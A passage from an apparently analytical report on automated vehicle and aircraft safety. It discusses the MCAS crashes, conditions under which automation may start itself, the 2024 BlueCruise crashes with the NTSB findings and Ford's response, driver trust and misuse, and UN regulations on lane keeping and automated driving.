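The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft was climbing normally after take-off, far from a stall, but with the flaps up, the false reading made MCAS's conditions for starting appear to be met. For a permission check, the reading was present and recent but wrong, and MCAS had no second reading to compare it with.

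Each time MCAS activated, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over almost ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switches, so the same fault could cause repeated unwanted movements. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft soon dived into the Java Sea.

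Pulling back on the control column stops some other automatic nose-down movements on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. Pilots could override MCAS by using two cutout switches to turn off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, but only if they found this solution in time. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft used the switches and landed safely.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval. It assumed that pilots would recognise any MCAS malfunction as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already had a checklist for. Most pilots first learned of MCAS after the Lion Air crash, when Boeing and the FAA directed them to that checklist.

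That was not enough to prevent the second crash. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, one sensor showed about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the other showed about 15. The crew used the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser had moved so far, and the aircraft was flying so fast, that moving the stabiliser back by hand was very difficult. They turned the electric motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed.

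The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column alone. Boeing also made the sensor disagreement alert work on every MAX and added MCAS to the manual. The FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

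Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, so this arrangement works only because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The comparison would miss the error if both sensors froze or jammed in the same position. The limits on how often and how forcefully MCAS can act are therefore at least as important as the second sensor, because they protect the pilots from errors that the comparison misses.

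### When the driver stops responding

When a driver faints on a motorway, the car may have plenty of time to react, but nobody can give it a command. Some cars then start steering and braking by themselves. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, checks whether the driver has stopped using the steering and pedals. If so, it gives warnings and brakes sharply to rouse the driver. If that has no effect, it keeps the car in its lane, turns on the hazard lights and stops the car.

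These systems can warn the driver before stopping the car. A driver who is awake can cancel the process by steering or pressing a pedal, so a false alarm usually causes nothing worse than an unpleasant jolt. Failure to respond to several warnings is good evidence that the driver is incapacitated. Stopping in a live lane is still risky, but the alternative is a moving car with nobody in control.

### Conditions for self-activation

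A machine should start itself only when there is a good reason for it to do so. There is one when no person can act in time and doing nothing would cause far more harm than a false start. Emergency braking and Auto GCAS meet both conditions. A person may be unable to act in time because events happen too fast or because the person is unconscious.

Even then, the system will sometimes start wrongly, and four further conditions limit the damage. Its action should be brief and limited, so that one false reading cannot keep producing new interventions. It should take readings from independent sources, so that a single fault cannot trigger it unnoticed. The user should be able to override it easily, ideally with a movement they would make anyway, such as steering or pulling back on the controls. The user should know that the system exists and how it behaves, because people cannot reliably override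 a system they don't know about.

| Condition | Emergency braking | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Motorway feature that starts itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person can act in time | Often | Often | Doubtful | No |
| Harm from inaction far above harm from a false start | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brief, bounded action | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent sensing | Varies by car | Partly | No | Varies by car |
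| Easy override | Usually | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the maker |

Auto GCAS gets only "partly" for sensing because its position and its map provide different information, and an error in either could mislead it. Emergency braking that uses only cameras is weaker on sensing than braking that also uses radar. A weakness in one condition matters less if the others are strong. For instance, a car that brakes for a second because of a shadow is much less dangerous than an aircraft that pushes its nose down every few seconds.

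A small automatic action is sometimes justified because it completes a command that a person has already given. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when a ground warning sounded. The pilots applied maximum thrust to climb but forgot that the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, were still out, and the plane crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

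### Whether convenience features qualify

Good safeguards don't justify letting a hands-free motorway feature start without a command. Such a feature can easily meet the conditions for override and disclosure, since the driver can take the wheel and the manufacturer can explain the feature and signal each start clearly. Some cars also check the road with both a map and a camera. These safeguards are good in any automated feature, including one that starts only on command.

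The driver is awake and already steering, and may have an hour of motorway ahead, so there is plenty of time to press a button. Once the feature starts, it may run for that whole hour. A car that waits can still offer the feature and start it a few seconds later, so self-activation saves only the button press. Because this benefit is so small, the threshold rule requires near certainty that conditions are suitable, whereas a 2% chance of a crash was enough in the emergency braking example.

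Automatic resumption after an override has the same problem. The case for letting a car move off by itself in a traffic jam is slightly stronger, because the car moves slowly and the driver can brake at once. However, waiting for the driver to tap the accelerator would take only a second or two, while a wrong start could injure someone walking between the stopped cars.

Automatic wipers and headlights also fail the two main conditions, since the driver has time to operate them, but few people would require drivers to press a button each time it rains. A needless wipe does almost no harm, so even a very small benefit justifies starting the wipers automatically. The conditions matter when the machine takes over steering, speed or another function that can injure someone.

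Lane keeping can be an emergency intervention or a convenience feature. A system that nudges the wheel when the car drifts towards oncoming traffic has a second or two to act, and the nudge ends once the car is back in its lane. If the system then keeps steering for the next twenty miles, it has become a convenience feature that the driver didn't request. The designer can avoid this by ending the intervention once the danger has passed and requiring the driver to request any further steering.

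## Convenience, misuse and trust

Requiring both a permission check and a button press makes a motorway feature less convenient. Each refusal or extra press is a small annoyance, but drivers sometimes react in ways that undo the protection.

### What a cautious design costs its user

On the motorway trip, the strict design needs only two presses on the motorway. On a road with patchy lane markings, though, the feature might drop out a dozen times in ten miles, each time requiring another press and a look at the display. Modes can change quickly in existing cars too. NTSB data from a Ford on a trip in Philadelphia show BlueCruise going from standby to off, back to standby, into hands-on mode and then into hands-free mode, all within 27 seconds. (The data don't show which changes the driver made.)

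A refusal is more annoying when the driver can't see a reason for it, as when the motorway is clear but the feature will not start. The cause may be a dirty camera or the driver's sunglasses, and the driver could fix either if the car displayed the reason. In the earlier error-rate example, the system refused 3% of valid requests at the original setting and 20% at the tightest. A commuter who makes four requests a day would be wrongly refused about once every eight days at the original setting and about four times in a five-day week at the tightest.

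A feature can also become unavailable at a map boundary where the road looks the same on both sides. The manufacturer may have a good reason for the boundary, such as a missing survey, but the driver can't see that reason or predict where the next boundary will be.

When the system refuses to start, most drivers only have to steer by hand. But a driver with severe shoulder pain may need steering assistance for long journeys, so the choice of approved roads affects which journeys are practical for them. A blind passenger who relies on driverless taxis cannot take over the driving, and if the taxi company withdraws from motorways, some trips may become too slow to be worth making. The average loss per refusal obscures how much these users lose, because there are few of them.

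### Disuse, misuse and calibrated trust

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, *disuse* means neglecting automation that would help. *Misuse* means relying on automation when or where people should not, often because they trust it beyond what it can do (overreliance). Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do in the current conditions. A driver with calibrated trust would use a hands-free feature on a clear motorway but keep watching for stopped vehicles it might miss.

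Disuse is easy to overlook because no one can trace crashes to it. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 regular users of three Level 2 systems. While recruiting them, the researchers turned away 256 other people, more than a quarter of the owners they reached, who had such a system but never or almost never used it. Some of these people may prefer to drive themselves, so wrong refusals are only one possible cause of disuse.

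Some drivers may stop trying to use a feature if the check keeps refusing to start it, and so lose its benefit even on good roads. Others look for a workaround. A Ford driver who cannot start hands-free mode can often use the hands-on mode, which has looser limits. Some drivers hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. A workaround like this defeats a safeguard even when the safeguard is right, so a check that refuses too often can prevent fewer starts outside the intended conditions than a more lenient one.

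Wrong starts encourage overreliance because most of them end well. A driver who uses a motorway feature on a road with junctions and arrives safely has some reason to think the limit was unnecessary. Good starts can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature meets a hazard it cannot handle once every 50,000 miles on average. The chance that a driver covers m miles without meeting one is about

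e^(−m / 50,000)

which is 82% after 10,000 miles. Most drivers would therefore go a year or so without seeing the feature fail. If 100,000 people each drove that far, they would meet about 20,000 such hazards between them, and many would have stopped watching for them.

The NTSB describes the same process. As drivers keep using a system, they come to trust it in certain conditions, such as on a straight road with little traffic, and stop paying attention there, although the system will eventually fail. Two crashes in early 2024 show how this can happen on roads where the permission check worked as designed.

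### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. It hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was roughly four times that at which Texas presumes impairment.

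The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or nearly 12 seconds at that speed. The Ford driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

BlueCruise's *driver monitoring* uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. It warns the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore look at the road about 4% of the time and never receive a warning. In San Antonio, the system classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds.

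The system had warned the driver twice after longer glances away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The Honda was already in view by the second warning. That warning apparently got him to look up, but not for long enough to recognise a stationary vehicle. The NTSB calculates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The car was also unlikely to stop by itself. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid needless braking, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles. The owner's manual does not specifically explain this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the system to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. Hands-free mode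 is available up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph the driver is the main protection against hitting a stopped vehicle.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. It hit a Hyundai that was stopped in the left lane behind a Toyota. According to the police, the Toyota had broken down and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked.

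The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the Ford driver, that cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and that she was probably using her phone. A picture from the monitoring camera, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence.

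Investigators tested this with a similar car and another driver, who held a phone in the same position. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking at the road. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Ford also did not design the system to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

Hands-free mode remained available in the roadworks because conditions there met all its requirements. The lanes were 11 feet wide instead of the usual 12, but still within Ford's limits. All the lanes were open and the markings were clear. The lower speed limit made no difference because BlueCruise responds to speed limits only when the driver also uses Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit. The car's speed indicates that this feature was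 off. Even if it had been on, the car could have approached the stopped vehicles at 65 mph, because drivers can set the feature to allow 20 mph over the limit.

A stricter check at the start might not have helped either. The car entered hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash. At the recorded speeds, it would have covered about 1.7 or 1.8 miles in that time. The first sign warning of the lower limit stood 1.2 miles before the crash site, so the mode probably started before the car reached that sign. To prevent the crash, BlueCruise would have had to slow the car or hand back control when the car reached the slower zone.

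Before both crashes, BlueCruise had started within its operating conditions as Ford defines them. If those conditions include a driver who is fit to supervise, the system started outside them in the Philadelphia crash, and the car had no sensor to detect that the driver was unfit. But refusing to start is safe only if the driver is able to drive without the system. It would not have been enough in Philadelphia, because an impaired driver can still drive by hand.

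In *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*, Funk (2026) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, believes people buy such a system with the "plan of using it to help them drive home drunk". Koopman gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is. The NTSB has again recommended that new vehicles detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving, which would address the problem.

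### The NTSB's recommendations and Ford's reply

In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring and driver assistance systems in its new vehicles. Driver monitoring should add up short distractions over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and space its alerts to minimize the time drivers spend looking away from the road. BlueCruise should run only when automatic emergency braking is on, and Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control should limit speeding according to the traffic, the road and what the system can handle.

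The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems, and to require those cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing such systems. The NTSB listed hands-free use in roadworks with reduced speed limits among BlueCruise's deficiencies, but did not ask Ford to prohibit it.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, already expects stricter monitoring. The system should warn drivers after they look away for three seconds. It should also detect when they have looked away from the road for a total of ten seconds in any 30-second period, and only looking ahead for two seconds resets that count. The San Antonio driver's brief glances would not have reset the count. He might still have avoided an extra warning if he had looked ahead for two seconds between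 the two earlier alerts.

According to ArcaMax, Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", that alcohol was a key factor, and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. The equipment worked as Ford designed it, but the NTSB found that the system's inability to respond to the stopped vehicle contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that Ford's poor integration of speed control contributed to the Philadelphia crash. As far as police could tell, alcohol did not impair the Ford driver in San Antonio.

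In a letter of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to reply within 90 days. Ford does not appear to have published a formal reply. According to CBT News, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time of the NTSB's hearing.

### When "available" comes to mean "safe"

Some critics of permission checks worry that the checks themselves create a hazard. The symbol showing that a feature is available means only that the car's tests have passed, but a driver may take it to mean that the road is safe and supervision is unnecessary. In San Antonio, the symbol could have been correct even though the car was travelling at a speed where it would probably not brake for a stopped vehicle.

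If drivers react this way, a useful check could do more harm than good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manufacturer's customers have 50 serious crashes a year while using a feature inside its operating conditions, and the check prevents another five outside them. If the symbol makes drivers inattentive enough to increase the 50 crashes by more than 10%, it causes more crashes than the check prevents. Most use of a well-enforced feature will be inside its conditions, so even a small loss of attention there matters.

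The survey by Mueller and colleagues gives some support to this worry. They questioned owners by phone and online in 2021:

| Answers from regular users | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable treating the system as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text at least sometimes, system on / off | 49% / 14% | 44% / 18% | 19% / 10% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, system on / off | 54% / 12% | 44% / 19% | 22% / 10% |

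(The NTSB gives the highest figure in the first row as 52%.) Super Cruise had both a geofence and a camera that monitored the driver, yet its users were the most likely to treat it as self-driving. We would expect this if a check makes drivers overconfident.

However, Autopilot ranked close behind, even though drivers could start it on almost any road with lane markings. The geofence therefore can't explain most of the difference between these two systems and ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may suggest self-driving more strongly than any symbol does. Its users were also older, with about 61% aged 55 or over, compared with 31% of Autopilot users. A good test would give similar drivers the same feature on the same roads, with and without the symbol, and measure how much they watched the road.

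Drivers also get ideas about a system from other sources, such as advertising. At the NTSB's hearing, chair Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford advertisement in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. The Wall Street Journal reported that in Ford's 2019 study of its unfinished system, 60% of drivers wrongly believed the system would bring the car back if it veered out of its lane.

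Changing what the car displays is a better response to drivers' overconfidence than removing the check, because without the check the same drivers could also start the feature on unsuitable roads. The display could name the hazard the driver has to handle, such as "watch for stopped vehicles" when the car is travelling too fast to deal with them reliably.

### Reminders and lockouts

Most cars respond to inattention with reminders, and some add a *lockout*, which prevents the driver from restarting the feature for a time. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how people adapt to both. The researchers gave Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation, trained them for an hour and a half, and recorded a month of their ordinary driving. The cars measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored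 the reminders long enough, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 reminders over more than 12,000 miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). (The NTSB's figure of a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles apparently comes from this study, so it is not separate evidence.)

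As the month went on, drivers answered reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate, but they also looked away from the road more and triggered more first reminders. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* adds that drivers took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each alert. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant. Reminders can therefore teach drivers to do what the sensor checks for without teaching them to supervise the car.

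Only 16 lockouts occurred, about one for every 240 reminders, and they became less common over time. The penalty may have caused this decline, or drivers may have grown familiar with the reminders, or both. The study cannot separate these effects because it had no group of drivers without lockouts. The decline also does not necessarily mean that drivers paid more attention, since they can learn to avoid lockouts by nudging the wheel in time while doing something else.

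Another month-long trial suggests that drivers are also less attentive with systems other than Autopilot. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* covers 29 people who used Volvo's Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the three groups got worse over time, while the third was highly distracted from the start.

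Owners seem more willing to accept lockouts than manufacturers might fear. A slim majority of those who had experienced one found it irritating, according to Fleet Management Weekly's account of the owner survey. But once the researchers explained the purpose, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. This shows that people approve of the idea, but they might still object to a particular lockout on their way home from work.

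### Comparing the remedies

Stating the reason for a refusal is probably the easiest remedy. A driver who sees "camera blocked" knows what to clean, and one who sees "no map data for this road" knows that pressing again is pointless. This should reduce trial and error and gives drivers less reason to conclude the feature is broken. The evidence is indirect, since the explanation in the survey concerned lockouts and the survey measured only opinions. A stated reason can also mislead if it sounds like the only obstacle. For example, a driver who cleans the camera may then assume the road is suitable.

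A car can also announce a boundary before reaching it. The system has data on where its map ends, so "hands-free ends in one mile" would be accurate and would give the driver time to prepare. Frequent announcements on a patchy map would become tiresome, though, and drivers might stop noticing them. The San Antonio driver responded quickly to two mode changes earlier in his trip, but this shows only that a prompt at the boundary can work.

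Shared steering, also called cooperative steering, lets the driver adjust the car's path within the lane without switching the system off. IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla vehicles, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Owners whose systems share steering were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, as IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports. The owners were answering about imagined situations and may behave differently on the road.

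The NTSB cites research in which shared steering made drivers more engaged but lane keeping less precise. Drivers can feel the imprecision, which discourages them from leaving the steering to the car. This benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise already allowed shared steering at the time of both fatal crashes, but neither driver was steering.

Graded capability means reducing what a feature does as conditions get harder, instead of switching it off. BlueCruise does this when it changes from hands-free to hands-on mode, which preserves some help but adds a mode that the driver can mistake for another. A lower maximum speed is easier to understand. At 45 mph, the Ford that crashed in Philadelphia would have had about 39% of the kinetic energy it had at 72.4 mph, and the NTSB found that the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help.

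Suspending the feature after repeated misuse mainly penalizes drivers who ignore reminders, but it also takes steering assistance away from someone who may be drowsy and still has to get home. A driver who loses the feature therefore needs a clear instruction to rest, and an impaired driver should not be driving at all.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reason for refusal | The car must identify the right reason | Indirect, from opinions about lockouts |
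| Announce the boundary | More messages | Two responses by one driver |
| Shared steering | Less precise lane keeping | A survey and research on hands-on systems |
| Graded capability | More modes, or slower journeys | Crash analysis, no trial of the remedy |
| Suspension after misuse | Loss of help for a driver who may be tired | 14 drivers, with no comparison group |

The first two are easy enough to implement that limited evidence is sufficient reason to adopt them. A lower speed in difficult conditions also deserves priority, because it reduces the harm of a crash even if the driver never looks up.

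Buyers can compare some safeguards through independent ratings. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, began rating Level 2 systems in 2023, and IIHS followed in 2024. IIHS tests, for example, whether a system notices a phone-like object in the driver's hand and whether a weight on the wheel can fool it. The two organisations disagree about some vehicles. The NTSB notes that both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with rival systems, yet its investigators found the flaws exposed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. A good rating shows that a car has better safeguards than its competitors, but not how often it crashes.

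### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

These drawbacks would be easier to accept if partial automation made driving safer. Ford says its technology has enabled more than half a billion miles of safe travel and is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. That condition matters a great deal, as it does in Tesla's defence of Autopilot. Homendy said in March 2026 that these systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", and contrasted them with automatic emergency braking, which has proved effective.

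Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli describe the evidence on crashes as mixed, citing studies from 2017 to 2022. The federal crash database can't resolve the disagreement. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, but the NTSB believes the database misses many crashes across the industry. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Homendy attributes Tesla's much larger total partly to better reporting. Even a complete count would not provide a comparison with manual driving, which is also missing for Autopilot.

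Until someone makes that comparison, designers who set a threshold for hands-free starts should count the benefit mainly as comfort.

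## What vehicle regulations require

Few regulators require both a permission check and a human command, though they have good reason to if a hands-free start mainly adds comfort. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement, and an approval authority assesses each model before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator usually intervenes afterwards.

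### Automated lane keeping: UN Regulation 157

The strictest rules cover automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) originally limited the feature to 60 km/h, but the current version allows up to 130 km/h.

UNECE requires the system to be off at each new engine start, except when a stop/start system restarts the engine automatically. It can then become active only "upon a deliberate action by the driver", and only if seven conditions hold:

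1. The driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt.
2. The driver is available to take over.
3. No failure affects the system's safe operation.
4. The system's data recorder is working.
5. The surroundings and the road infrastructure allow the system to operate.
6. The system has passed its self-check.
7. The road is closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and a physical barrier or gap separates traffic in opposite directions.

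The fifth condition covers limits that the manufacturer sets, such as how much rain the sensors can handle, while the regulator wrote the seventh. General Motors could add undivided highways to Super Cruise's map, but no manufacturer can do that with a system approved under this regulation. Roads like the two Florida highways where Tesla drivers died would almost certainly fail the seventh condition, because cyclists are normally allowed on them.

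The regulation defines an off mode and an active mode, with no standby mode between them. If the driver tries to activate the system when it is unavailable, the car must display that it has refused the request. The car should therefore refuse if the driver presses the button in the side street, although no clause expressly forbids it from storing the request and acting on it later. The car does not have to give the reason for refusing.

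If a condition fails while the system is driving, the system must normally issue a takeover request immediately. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if nobody responds. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins that stop, and it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². A car that held 130 km/h (36 m/s) for those ten seconds would need

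36 × 10 + 36² / (2 × 4) ≈ 520 metres

A camera that first recognises cones 200 metres ahead cannot provide this distance. The rule treats such cones as an unplanned event, so the system has to issue the request only when it detects the cones. After such a completed emergency stop, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

The driver switches the system off with the same control that starts it, and the manufacturer must guard against accidental presses, for example by requiring a double press. At Level 3, an accidental switch-off could leave nobody driving. A driver who is holding the wheel can also take over by steering or braking. When the system switches off, it may not hand over to another feature that continuously steers or propels the car. Two drivers in the Gothenburg study expected Level 3 to hand over to Level 2, which this rule prohibits.

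### Driver assistance: UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, has weaker requirements for both the command and the check. It requires the system to be off at the start of each journey, even if the driver left it on last time, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. But "on" includes standby. The regulation doesn't require a second command before the system moves from standby to active, so a driver can press the button at home and the car can start steering on the motorway.

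In effect, the regulation requires one command per journey. Some American designs require less. On some 2026 General Motors models, for example, Super Cruise may still be enabled from the previous trip, which would apparently violate the regulation if the company sold them under it.

The regulation lists five conditions for the check. The driver must be in the seat and belted, the system must be able to monitor the driver's attention, it must have detected no failure that affects safety, and the car's other safety systems must be working. The fifth condition is that the system "has not detected to be outside of its system boundaries".

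That wording is much less strict than Regulation 157, which requires that the surroundings actually allow the system to operate. Under Regulation 171, the system may start unless it detects a problem, even if it cannot tell whether the conditions are suitable. In the earlier invented example, a check missed 10 of 500 requests made outside the operating conditions. All 10 wrong starts would satisfy Regulation 171's fifth condition, because the system detected no problem, but each would fail to meet a condition in Regulation 157.

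One argument for the weaker wording is that a Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be watching the road, can notice boundaries that the sensors cannot detect. But that requires the driver to pay attention, which the drivers in both fatal BlueCruise crashes failed to do.

The manufacturer also chooses the boundaries. The regulation distinguishes motorways from other roads but does not confine Level 2 systems to either. If a company declares "motorways only" as a boundary and its cars can detect the type of road, the system must not start on other roads. This restriction would not apply if the company declared every road with lane markings to be inside the boundary. The company could not easily tell customers something different, because the information it gives drivers must cover the system's boundaries and not be misleading.

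Several other clauses would change the American systems described earlier:

- The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the Level 2 system may become active only if the car's other safety systems are working. BlueCruise can run with emergency braking switched off.
- The driver may not set a default margin above the speed limit. Ford allows up to 20 mph.
- The system must tell the driver in good time when it detects that it is approaching a boundary.
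- The manufacturer must prevent rapid switching between standby and active.

Whether a system may resume control without driver input depends on what interrupted it. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system may not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. After an emergency braking system has stopped the car, the Level 2 system also needs some driver input before moving off. If the driver presses the accelerator, speed control resumes automatically afterwards. For steering, the regulation gives the driver priority during the override but requires no new command when it ends, so it would apparently allow BlueCruise's automatic resumption after steering.

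### Manoeuvres the car begins itself

The 2024 text of Regulation 171 had a heading for manoeuvres that the system initiates but left the detailed requirements blank. A first series of amendments, binding from 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), added those requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the amendments provide for these manoeuvres and for systems that do not require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

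The general limits in the 2024 text apply to every manoeuvre, whether the driver or the system initiates it. The car needs sensors with enough range to the front, side and rear. The system may not start a manoeuvre if it detects a risk of collision in the car's path or a disengaged driver, or while it is warning the driver to pay attention. When the system initiates the manoeuvre, it must give the driver enough notice to react, at least three seconds where possible.

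Three seconds is enough time for the driver to cancel a lane change, but the car doesn't wait for approval, so it changes lanes even if the driver misses the message. The driver has already switched on the feature that performs these manoeuvres, so being allowed to perform them doesn't allow the car to switch the feature on by itself.

A second series would go further by allowing system-initiated manoeuvres hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all roads, including city streets, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a critique by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group. The group objects that the car takes on more of the driving while the driver remains fully responsible, and that a camera can confirm where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road.

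Some governments have similar doubts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) covers the January 2026 meeting where the UN working party approved the second series and sent it for a final vote in June. Norway warned that the extensions may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and is not meant to correct safety failings, and the working party's chair said safety data from any delegation would be welcome. Regulators were therefore expanding what the car may start by itself before they had the data to judge the previous step.

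Regulators have also discussed letting drivers take their hands off the wheel on more roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a proposal to let systems withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like roads" at up to 130 km/h. China objected that the category does not fit its road classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

### Automated driving: UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

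On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include countries such as the United States and China that do not use UN type approval.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect about a month later, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027.

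Unlike Regulation 157, both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. This approach suits rules that have to cover vehicles from small quadricycles to buses and heavy lorries, including some without a steering wheel. A requirement that the driver press a button could not apply to a vehicle with no driver. The drawback is that the rules give buyers no list of conditions in which the vehicle will not start.

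The guidance that accompanies the rules had to define when a system is operating outside its operational design domain (ODD). One draft contained the phrase "activates accepts activation", apparently because the drafters had not settled on one verb. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a compromise that keeps only "activates".

The two verbs differ over who starts the system and when. A system accepts activation when it responds to someone's request, whereas it activates when it begins to drive, whether or not anyone asked. Here is how each verb would apply to a motorway feature in a residential street:

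| What happens | "Accepts activation" outside the ODD | "Activates" outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| A person presses the button and the feature starts there | Yes | Yes |
| A person presses the button and the feature waits for the motorway | Arguably yes | No |
| The feature starts there with no request | Arguably no | Yes |

"Activates" is the better word because the danger begins when the machine takes control. It covers a system that starts itself in the wrong place, where a manufacturer might otherwise argue that the system had accepted nothing. It also allows commands given in advance, so another clause would have to require a new human command for each start.

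The same compromise replaces "the ADS" (automated driving system) with "an ADS feature". This matters when a car has both a parking feature and a motorway feature. In a car park, the car is inside the parking feature's ODD but outside the motorway feature's, and the guidance should apply to whichever feature is driving. The compromise also replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which doesn't imply that somebody is to blame.

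The guidance explains the rules "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It could still affect which designs an approval authority accepts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date.

### Valet parking in the European Union

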